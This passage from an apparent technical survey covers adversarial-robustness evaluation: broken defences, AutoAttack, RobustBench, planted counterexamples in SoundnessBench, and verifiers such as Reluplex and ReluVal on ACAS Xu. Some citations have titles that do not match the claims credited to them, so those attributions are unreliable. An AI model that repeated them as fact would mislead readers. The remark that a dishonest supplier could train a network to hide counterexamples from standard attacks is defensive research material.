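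A fifth defence, which switches off neurons at random, also fell to 0% accuracy. Its authors had tested it with a single gradient step computed from one random draw. A method for detecting adversarial examples, which its authors had not proposed as a defence, fell to 5%. The new attack only partially succeeded against Defense-GAN, which cleans handwritten digits with a generative model and kept 55%.

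The two remaining defences withstood the new attacks. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, in which a network learns from the adversarial examples that PGD finds during training. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other was a variant whose reported accuracy, 16% at half the ε, fell only to 15%.

Adversarial training works only if the attack that generates its training examples is effective. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under attack for a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. That is well below what adversarial training achieves alone, because the network had learned only from examples that a weak attack could find. The paper's own results already showed that the true robust accuracy could not have been 80%, since adversarial examples made for a different network had lowered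 accuracy to 67%.

Athalye and colleagues list this kind of result among five warning signs of a failing search:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds counterexamples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on ε still fails on some images.

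The last sign proves that an attack has missed counterexamples. If every pixel may take any value, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so a counterexample exists unless the network gives the same answer to everything. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks in voting, describes an attack with this freedom that still left a network with 16% accuracy. This reasoning shows, without a verifier, that the accuracy should have been zero.

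Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs as a sufficient test for obfuscated gradients, although some networks with obfuscated gradients don't show them.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adapted attacks

Two years later, testing had improved, and nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and weakened all of them. The table gives nine of the image defences. The limit ε differs between rows but is the same within a row except where noted.

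| Defence | Authors' result | After re-evaluation | Why the first attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | The scores jump after tiny changes, so each gradient holds only in a minute region |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Rounding errors ruined the gradient |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Ten steps, each too short |
| A new training loss | 24% | under 0.5% | The standard objective did not suit the unusual scores |
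| EMPIR (a vote of three networks) | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 | The authors used standard attacks only |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | The attack averaged the results of failed searches |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | The gradients ignored the defence's randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | The objective could improve without changing the answer |
| The Odds are Odd (a detector) | 71.4% detected | 0% detected | The attack produced the abnormal confidence that the detector looks for |

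The other three image defences also failed. One compresses images before classifying them, and its paper reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 pixels changed. The paper tested the defence only with examples made for the network without compression. An attack on the whole system needed to change a median of about 15 pixels, the same as for an undefended network. The accuracy of a classifier built from generative models fell below 5%. A second detector fell to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without flagging a single attack. Its original evaluation had combined four separate goals in one objective and used a version of PGD that left out a standard step.

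Tramèr and colleagues report each stage of their attack on the ensemble-diversity defence. They started with the original authors' trained networks and evaluation code. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Fifty steps brought it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. More steps made no further difference, but three repetitions lowered the figure to 7%, and a different kind of attack lowered it to 5% and then, after several repetitions, to 0%. When an attack stops improving, the cause may therefore be the limits of its method rather than a lack of further adversarial examples.

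A badly chosen objective is harder to spot, since more computation doesn't fix it. In asymmetrical adversarial training, each class has its own detector, and the model picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The paper's original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 4.1 and its closest rival 3.2, a change that adds 5 to both greatly improves this objective but leaves the margin at 0.9. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore maximise the objective without finding a counterexample.

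The counterexamples found in 2020 already existed when the defences' authors reported finding none, but the original attacks had missed them. In many cases the re-evaluation used the authors' released networks, so only the attack had changed. For twelve of the thirteen defences, the original authors replied to Tramèr and colleagues and confirmed the results.

Tramèr and colleagues add an informal "no-free-lunch" rule that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. The ten-input network with the movable dent is an example. They also conclude that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand for the specific defence.

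### Standard tests and a public leaderboard

Other researchers thought automation could still remove most of the errors. Evaluation guidelines had existed since 2019. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), they recommend adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks, and checks that each attack has converged. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could make mistakes, and blamed the need to tune an attack afresh for every defence. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings to choose.

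Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masked gradients don't affect it. One of the PGD versions also removes the problem behind defensive distillation, because its objective divides the margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. For the ship this gives 0.9/5.1, or about 0.18. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives 90/510, the same number.

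Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than 10%. They described AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not a definitive one.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack. They run AutoAttack on each defence independently of its authors, and a separate column records the lowest accuracy under any reported attack. The figures became far more stable. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in their paper, the two columns differ by at most 0.06 percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which many groups had attacked for years, the best attack beat the second best by 0.03 points. In a later copy of the table, in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas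 Carlini's website, the top entry has 71.07% in both columns. However, the second column changes only when somebody reports a stronger attack, so equal figures may also mean that nobody has tried very hard to find one.

Much of this stability comes from the leaderboard's entry rules. Croce and colleagues exclude networks whose gradients are mostly zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that run an optimisation loop on each input. Standard attacks fail most often on these designs. One entry that satisfied the rules had a published accuracy under attack of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and thirty restarts of Square Attack lowered that to 7.40%. AutoAttack now warns users when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, since this suggests that the gradients were misleading.

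### Later revisions

AutoAttack is still the leaderboard's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but it can greatly overestimate the robustness of defences that fall outside the leaderboard's rules. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a defence that combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions with predictions from several layers of the network. Under AutoAttack, the defence kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. An attack adapted to the defence, using only known techniques, reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. The defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions had made the loss so uneven that gradient descent got stuck.

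The first version of that re-evaluation had a bug that let the attack change pixels by up to ten times the permitted amount, so some of its "counterexamples" lay outside the perturbation set. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the error. Zhang and colleagues published corrected figures, and they now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

Some revisions concern adversarial training, the approach with the best record. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites work showing that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings and so appear more robust than it is. Other defences clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The review reports that software used to test them computed the gradients through the cleaning step incorrectly. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà,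 Pintor and colleagues complain that researchers still test with unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computing.

### How often do failed attacks mislead?

Many defences by competent researchers withstood their authors' attacks and passed peer review, then failed when re-evaluated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The rate of such failures among all published defences is much harder to give.

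The ICLR study comes closest to measuring how often such defences fail, because it covers every defence of its type at one conference. Seven of the nine failed. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, but they reported results for every defence they chose, so they did not select for failure. In Croce and Hein's larger sample, about a quarter of the classifiers lost more than 10% in robust accuracy. None of these figures applies to an ordinary network tested with today's methods.

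Selective publication of both defences and re-evaluations distorts the numbers. A defence is more likely to be published if its accuracy under attack is high, and hiding counterexamples from the attack is one way to raise that accuracy. Published defences may therefore have misleading accuracy figures more often than other networks do. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers don't regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to break many at once. A re-evaluation that finds nothing new is presumably even harder to publish.

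The lower figures after re-evaluation are also upper bounds on robustness. Tramèr and colleagues think a better attack is unlikely to reduce the 37% for asymmetrical adversarial training much further. They give sensible reasons but acknowledge that their evidence is empirical.

Most published defences have never faced an independent attack. Carlini and colleagues searched a decade of papers and found 1,652 that might describe a defence against adversarial examples. They narrowed these down to 211 that clearly did, had public code and differed enough from one another. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the code of only 46. The rest usually failed because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. An outsider would therefore struggle to repeat the original attack on most of these defences, let alone try a better one.

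## Counterexamples planted where strong attacks miss them

The failed attacks on published defences misled people only until somebody ran a better attack. When nobody has broken a network, it may have no counterexamples, or they may just be hard to find. Researchers can remove this doubt by planting a counterexample. They then know before the attack starts that one exists, so an attack that finds none has missed it.

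### Testing an attack with an easy counterexample

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, used planted counterexamples to check how well other researchers had tested their defences. They kept the whole defended network except its last layer, and did the following for each test image:

1. Sample some points well inside the box around the image and others on its surface, exactly ε away.
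2. Train a new last layer that puts the image and the inner points in one class and the surface points in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
3. Run the defence's original attack on the modified network. Every sampled surface point is now a counterexample, so a good attack should find one.

An attack passes the test if it finds the planted counterexamples for at least 95% of the images. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the attack used in the original evaluation failed. One of these defences claimed 60.15% accuracy, and nobody had yet broken it. Its original attack found the planted counterexamples for only 4% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues then read the evaluation code and found that some of the network's internal settings kept changing during the attack. When they froze these settings and ran 75 steps of PGD instead of 20, the attack succeeded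 on every image in the test, and the defence's accuracy fell to 1% or less. A second previously unbroken defence, which tried to detect adversarial examples, fell from 99% to below 12%.

Passing the test is weak evidence that an attack is good, since two flawed evaluations passed it. One used a competent attack but pushed images away from the network's own answer instead of the correct label, so it sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one. The test can't detect this mistake because the modified network classifies every original image correctly. In the other case the test was too easy, and random sampling alone succeeded on more than 75% of the images.

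The test gets harder as the new layer's decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes, moves closer to the planted points, because an attack then has a smaller region to find. For one defence, two weak attacks did worse as the boundary moved closer, while a stronger attack still succeeded every time. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that even a strong attack may fail a test that is too hard, so they adjust the difficulty to a reasonable level.

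### Training a network to hide its counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench to test the part of a verifier that produces proofs. That part never runs if the verifier's initial attack succeeds, so the benchmark needs counterexamples that attacks miss.

SoundnessBench uses small networks, each trained to classify 20 points with random coordinates between −1 and 1 and random labels from two classes. A point has 10, 25 or 75 coordinates, and ε is 0.2 or 0.5. For ten of the points, the researchers chose a second point to become a counterexample. They moved every coordinate of the original up or down by 98% to 100% of ε, which puts the second point close to a corner of the box. A box with 25 inputs has about 34 million corners, and one with 75 inputs has about 4 × 10²².

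Training then combined two conflicting objectives. The first makes the planted point p a counterexample. In terms of the margin h, its loss is

max(0, h(p) + 0.01).

This loss is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training stops increasing the lead, whereas the usual loss would keep increasing it without limit. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find, probably because the margin then slopes down toward it from farther away, and PGD can follow that slope. They compared the two losses on one type of network in four settings. The average number of the ten planted counterexamples that stayed hidden ranged from 0 to 1.2 with the usual loss and from 5.8 to 10 with the capped loss.

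The second objective is adversarial training on the boxes around all 20 points. This conflicts with the first objective, and correcting the network at the newest points PGD had found often made its answers wrong at points from earlier rounds. The researchers therefore stored the changes PGD had found in the last 300 rounds and trained on all of them, a method they call a sliding window. No planted counterexample stayed hidden with a window of one or ten rounds, but an average of 3.6 to 8 of the ten did with 100 rounds.

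### How the attacks did

Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks and planted ten points in each, and all 260 became real counterexamples. They then attacked each box with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. That is five million steps per box, compared with 2,000 for the stronger of the two MNIST attacks by Mądry and colleagues described earlier. The attacks found no counterexample in 206 of the 260 boxes. They missed at least seven of the ten planted counterexamples in 22 networks, including ten networks where they missed all of them. They also found none around another 260 points where no counterexample had been planted.

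For each of those ten networks, accuracy under attack on the 20 points is 100%, but the true robust accuracy is at most 50%. An ordinary evaluation would have reported the 100%, and the attacks here used far more computation than those in most published evaluations.

The benchmark contains only the 206 counterexamples that survived, so these attacks fail on all of them by construction. The 79% survival rate measures how well the training method hides counterexamples, not how often attacks fail on other networks.

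To see why the attacks failed, the researchers measured how far the planted points were from the decision boundary in two of the networks. The average distance was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ in a network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, and 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ in one with 75 inputs and ε = 0.2. They used PGD to find the nearest correctly classified point, so the true distances may be smaller.

In the first of these networks, a cube that extends 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ from its centre in every direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the box. The counterexamples may extend much further in some directions, so 10⁻⁸² isn't the chance of hitting one at random. But it suggests a far smaller target than the dent in the earlier ten-input network, which filled one part in 3.7 billion.

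### What the verifiers returned

Zhou and colleagues gave the verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and Marabou 100 seconds for each box. The verifiers rarely found the planted counterexamples either. PyRAT found none of the 206. α,β-CROWN found ten when it split ReLUs and seven when it split the inputs, as calculated from the published averages.

Of the 206 hidden counterexamples, 137 are in ReLU networks built only from standard fully connected and convolutional layers. No verifier answered "proved" for any of these. The verifiers found a few of the counterexamples and returned no answer for the rest, as a sound method should when it runs out of time. On some of the other networks, three of the verifiers wrongly answered "proved" because of bugs.

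In the networks with a single convolutional layer, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 45% of the boxes without a planted counterexample. It failed to do so for the rest, some of which may well be robust, so a failed proof was as uninformative as PGD's "none found". But the verifier could also return "proved", and on these networks it did so only for boxes without a planted counterexample, while PGD returned "none found" for boxes with and without one.

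Some verifiers have since become much better at finding planted counterexamples. The 2025 verification competition used a version of SoundnessBench with 50 problems, all of which had a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN found all 50 and NeuralSAT found 30. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed this benchmark, so α,β-CROWN's perfect score isn't an independent measure of how well the counterexamples were hidden.

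The 2026 version had 60 problems, including some true claims, which have no counterexample. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck, a new verifier, found 39. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches with plain PGD, found none. A counterexample is hidden only from particular attacks, and Zhou and colleagues recommend training new networks whenever verifiers adopt a stronger attack.

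### SobolBox, a search that answers "holds"

SobolBox, a competition entrant by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, reports that a claim holds when its search finds no violation. It runs the network on points spread evenly through the box, improves the most extreme results by local optimisation, and records the range of the resulting outputs. The search finds no violation if no value in that range would violate the claim.

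Unlike the range from interval arithmetic, this one is never wider than the true range and may be narrower, so it can leave out the outputs that matter. On the ten-input network with the movable dent, a search like this would almost certainly find only the value 0.5 and return "holds", whether or not the network is robust. Das calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

The organisers scored the 2025 results twice. Under the strict scoring, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the claim with no numerical tolerance when they ran the network. The other scoring allowed a discrepancy of up to 10⁻⁶ because rounding differs between machines.

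| SobolBox | 2025, strict | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Holds" answers counted as correct | 1,122 | 740 | 204 |
| Results counted as incorrect | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The second row also includes any cases where the tool reported a counterexample but did not supply a valid one, but the difference between the two 2025 columns comes entirely from 382 "holds" answers that changed from correct to incorrect. All of them concern safeNLP, a set of 1,080 problems about small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs.

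The higher count is probably closer to the truth. In 2025 α,β-CROWN answered every safeNLP problem, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. SobolBox still had 795 "holds" answers counted as correct under the strict scoring on the same problems, so at least 362 of them contradict a counterexample from α,β-CROWN.

Another 33 of the incorrect results came from networks that encode logic puzzles. A counterexample to one of these is a list of zeros and ones that solves the puzzle, so a local search has little to guide it. The benchmark has 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, and SobolBox solved only ten. For 2026, Das added a search designed for zeros and ones. It never returns "holds", and it solved 49 of the 50 solvable puzzles.

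SobolBox made fewer errors in 2026 largely because it returned "holds" much less often, and never on safeNLP. The organisers had also changed the rules. A counterexample that fails the exact check because of rounding no longer counts against a tool that returned "holds", so the two years' error counts are not directly comparable.

The scoring gives unsound tools some reason to guess. A wrong answer loses only fifteen times as many points as a correct one earns, so a tool that answers "holds" after a failed search gains points on average if fewer than one in sixteen of these answers is wrong. On safeNLP in 2025, with the tolerance, about half of these answers were wrong, and SobolBox scored −54,170 points.

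### Are these networks too artificial?

SoundnessBench shows that a large gap between attack accuracy and true robust accuracy is possible, but not that such gaps are common. Its networks have memorised 20 random labels and were trained specifically to defeat PGD, so they are unlike the networks people use. Zhou and colleagues accept that their networks are small and synthetic, and compare the benchmark to fuzzing, which tests software with artificial inputs chosen to expose bugs.

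The safeNLP results suggest that PGD can be very reliable on some networks. These networks were trained on real sentences, with adversarial training but no attempt to hide counterexamples. In 2026 α,β-CROWN again answered all 1,080 problems, with 662 counterexamples and 418 proofs. The plain PGD in SuperSimple also found 662 counterexamples. It failed only where none existed, but we know this only because a verifier proved the other 418 claims. A year earlier, SobolBox had searched the same kind of network and missed hundreds of counterexamples, so one attack's success doesn't show that another attack will succeed.

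The planted counterexamples may also be too sensitive to small input changes to matter in practice. If the inputs were 8-bit pixels scaled to run from −1 to 1, adjacent pixel values would differ by 2/255, or about 0.008. That is 30 times the average distance to the decision boundary in the first network measured above, so rounding to the nearest storable image would probably remove most of the counterexamples.

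The test by Zimmermann and colleagues is harder to dismiss as artificial, because it changes only the last layer of a real defence. Its counterexamples are also much easier to find, but most of the original attacks missed them. In four cases, even the improved attack that had broken the defence failed the test, so the accuracy of those defences may be even lower than the re-evaluations found.

SoundnessBench is more directly relevant when someone has a reason to hide a counterexample. The earlier one-input and ten-input networks needed hand-chosen weights, but Zhou and colleagues used ordinary gradient-based training with an extra term in the loss. A dishonest supplier could do the same, and a customer who tested the network with PGD and AutoAttack might find nothing wrong. So far the researchers have tried the method only on small networks with 20 data points, and it may not work on a full-sized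 image classifier.

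## Exhaustive proofs for aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a long-standing test case for verifiers and, unlike the synthetic SoundnessBench, comes from aviation. It is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that takes sensor readings about a nearby aircraft, the "intruder", and advises its own aircraft whether to turn. Its developers stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing the table with neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes.

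*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) verified an early prototype of these networks. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Six layers of 50 ReLUs follow, 300 in total. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is selected, whereas an image classifier selects the class with the highest score.

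Earlier certification work on the system included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks with continuous inputs, because inputs between the tested cases could still produce a faulty advisory.

### Claims about whole regions of flight

The robustness claims in earlier sections concerned a small box around one test input. The ten ACAS Xu properties instead cover whole regions of flight situations. Three examples show the range:

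- **Property 1.** If the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away (about 10.6 miles) and much slower than the aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.
- **Property 3.** If the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". Both aircraft are fast here, at 960 feet per second or more.
- **Property 7.** If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn. This covers every direction and heading, all distances up to 60,760 feet and the full range of speeds.

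We can still write these claims in terms of a margin. For property 3, the margin is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest other score, and the claim is that this margin is positive throughout the region. The region is still a box, but its sides are now in feet, radians and feet per second.

### How Reluplex works

Before 2017, the dedicated tools for verifying neural networks could handle only very small ones, such as a network with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. General-purpose solvers did not help much. Katz and colleagues tested Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight easy problems from two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit for each problem. Gurobi solved three within a second each and timed out on the other five, all of which required splitting into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

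Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Simplex works with linear equations and a lower and upper limit for each variable. It gives each variable a value so that every equation holds, though some values may be outside their limits. It then repeatedly moves one variable back within its limits and adjusts others to keep the equations true. If all the limits hold, it has found a solution. If a variable is outside its limits and no other variable has room to move in the direction needed to bring it back, no solution exists.

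A ReLU doesn't fit into this scheme because it isn't linear. Reluplex treats each ReLU's input z and output r as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate r = ReLU(z). When it finds a pair that does, it changes one of the two so that the equation holds. This may push other variables outside their limits, and Reluplex then repairs those in turn.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that returns its input when the input x is between 0 and 1. It has two ReLUs, with inputs z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, and its output is y = r₁ + r₂. The task is to find an x for which y is between 0.5 and 1:

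1. Start with every variable at 0. All equations hold, but y is below its limit of 0.5.
2. Raise y to 0.5, and raise r₁ to 0.5 to keep the equation y = r₁ + r₂ true.
3. The first ReLU is now broken, since r₁ is 0.5 but z₁ is 0. Raise z₁ to 0.5.
4. The other equations now require x = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5.
5. The second ReLU is correct, since r₂ is 0 and z₂ is negative. Everything holds, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

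Reluplex solved this without splitting either ReLU, and it can also prove some claims that way. Suppose we ask for an output between 1.5 and 2 instead. Since x is at most 1, r₁ is at most 1, and since z₂ is never positive, r₂ is 0. The output can't exceed 1, so no solution exists.

Repairs can also repeat endlessly. To prevent this, Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU. When a ReLU has been repaired five times, Reluplex splits the problem into one case where that ReLU is on and another where it is off. The search therefore always ends, as it does with the branch-and-bound method described earlier. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the rest as on or off.

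### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues tested each property on the networks it applies to, which gave 171 problems. In each problem, Reluplex searched for an input that violates the property. The times and splits below are totals over the problems that Reluplex solved.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
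| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours | 372,903 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
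| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timeout | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

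Reluplex returned 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and timed out five times. The solved problems took about ten days and three million splits in total. Each network has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns, so the search ruled out nearly all of them in large groups. Splits were nested at most 21 to 69 deep, depending on the property, well short of 300.

The 35 counterexamples for property 2 showed acceptable behaviour. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the property was wrong. A later verifier showed that two of the 35 were products of rounding errors rather than real counterexamples. The counterexample for property 8 revealed a genuine fault. The network disagreed with the original table on that input, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. Katz and colleagues planned to have the network retrained.

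The proofs show that a network gives a suitable advisory in each situation within a region, but not that an aircraft following a series of these advisories will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest settling that question by combining their method with an existing analysis of the aircraft's movements.

Small boxes are much easier to verify than large ones. Katz and colleagues also tested ordinary robustness claims around five inputs to one network, using five box sizes. For the hardest input, the proof took 6 seconds when each coordinate could change by up to 0.01, and four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

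### Splitting the inputs instead

Because these networks have only five inputs, a verifier can split the input region instead of splitting ReLUs. In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) built ReluVal, a verifier that works this way. It bounds the network's output over a box of inputs, and if the bound doesn't settle the claim, it checks whether the box's midpoint is a counterexample. If the midpoint isn't one, ReluVal halves the range of one input and repeats the process on both halves of the box.

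One of their examples is a small steering network with two inputs, a distance x from 4 to 6 and an angle y from 1 to 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The claim is that the output never exceeds 20. Interval arithmetic puts the first neuron between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11, so the output could be as high as 27 − 5 = 22. This doesn't prove the claim. Now halve the range of y:

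- For y from 1 to 3, the neurons lie between 11 and 21 and between 5 and 9, so the output is at most 16.
- For y from 3 to 5, they lie between 17 and 27 and between 7 and 11, so the output is at most 20.

The claim is proved after one cut. Smaller boxes reduce the error that interval arithmetic makes when several neurons depend on the same inputs.

ReluVal can often avoid the cut by keeping formulas instead of numbers. Both neurons in the example are always on, so the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16. For an unstable neuron, ReluVal may have to replace the formula with numbers, which loosens the bound. To choose which input to halve, it uses bounds on the gradient to estimate which one affects the output most. Choosing inputs this way reduced running times by up to 96%.

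On average, ReluVal was about 200 times faster than Reluplex on ACAS Xu. In Wang and colleagues' own runs, property 6 took ReluVal 47 seconds and Reluplex 61 hours. ReluVal also settled property 7 in 2.6 hours, after Reluplex had timed out on it. Property 2 took about 33 hours with either tool. Part of ReluVal's advantage comes from hardware, because its separate boxes are easy to distribute over many processor cores, while Reluplex's search is hard to distribute.

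Wang and colleagues also compared ReluVal with the attack that Carlini and Wagner had used against defensive distillation. They chose 40 ACAS Xu problems that all had counterexamples, and ReluVal found one for every problem. The attack succeeded on 6 of the 40 with ten random starting points and on 24 with fifty. An attacker could have tried many more starting points, so these numbers don't show the attack's limit. But someone who ran only the attack with fifty starting points would have missed the counterexamples in 16 problems.

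A verifier that works with boxes can also map where a network fails. In one test, Wang and colleagues fixed four inputs and let the distance vary from 400 to 10,000 feet. ReluVal cut this range into about 262,000 pieces, proved 163,915 of them safe and found counterexamples in 98,229. All the counterexamples were at distances above 6,402 feet.

### When halving comes to an end

We can apply this search to the earlier one-input network with the dent at x = 0.7. For c = 4, the network's lowest margin is 0.1. Repeatedly halving the interval from −1 to 1 and using plain interval arithmetic gives a proof with 14 final boxes, the narrowest of which are 1/32 wide. Most of the boxes are near the dent or to its right, where all three ReLUs are on and interval arithmetic gives loose bounds.

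The network is Lipschitz, meaning there is a limit on how fast its output can change. The same holds for the interval calculation. For a box with sides no longer than w, the calculated range of the margin is at most L·w wide, for some fixed number L. This range contains the true margin of every input in the box, so its lower end is at least m\* − L·w, where m\* is the smallest margin in the whole region. Once w is less than m\*/L, the lower bound is positive and the verifier can close the box.

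The second part is that m\* is positive if the claim is true. The region is compact (bounded and including its edges), so a continuous function on it reaches its lowest value. A margin that is positive everywhere therefore can't get arbitrarily close to zero. One box size then works everywhere, and finitely many boxes of that size cover the region. In the example, L is 16 and m\* is 0.1, so any width below 0.00625 is guaranteed to be enough. The search finished much sooner because the guarantee assumes the worst case.

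If m\* is negative, the search also ends, as long as it eventually examines every open box. The margin is continuous, so the counterexamples fill a small region, and the midpoint of some box eventually lands in it. For c = 6, this happens at x = 0.6875, the midpoint of the box from 0.625 to 0.75.

The search may never end when m\* is exactly zero. For c = 5, the margin is zero at x = 0.7 and positive everywhere else nearby. Any small box from a to b with 0.7 inside it has an interval bound of −5(b − 0.7), which is negative however small the box is, so the verifier can't close it. It can't find the counterexample either, because the midpoints are all fractions whose denominators are powers of two, and 0.7 isn't. Counting a tie as a correct answer wouldn't help, because the bound would still be below zero. The linear program used with ReLU splitting found this counterexample at once.

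Input splitting is therefore not complete in the strict sense, although an exact zero is unlikely in a trained network. But because the proof behind it does not rely on units being on or off, it also covers smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh, as Wang and colleagues note. ReluVal itself supported only piecewise linear functions.

The main obstacle is the number of inputs. If we cut the range of each of d inputs into N parts, we get Nᵈ boxes. Halving every range once gives 32 boxes for five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. A verifier doesn't have to cut every input, but many pixels in an image each loosen the bound a little, so cutting a few rarely helps much. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which presents a successor to ReluVal, says that halving inputs becomes drastically less efficient as their number grows.

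ReluVal did verify some images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs. It proved robustness for 956 of 1,000 images when each pixel could change by one grey level out of 255, and for 721 when it could change by two. The share of images it verified fell quickly towards zero as the limit rose to five. Few neurons are unstable in such small boxes, so the first bounds were probably almost good enough without cutting the boxes.

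### Why no method can be fast on every network

Reluplex and ReluVal both take exponential time in the worst case. A better algorithm probably can't avoid this, because the underlying problem is NP-complete.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which is to say that P ≠ NP.

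In 2017, Katz and colleagues published a proof that deciding whether a given box of inputs to a ReLU network contains a counterexample is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identifies gaps in that proof and repairs them.

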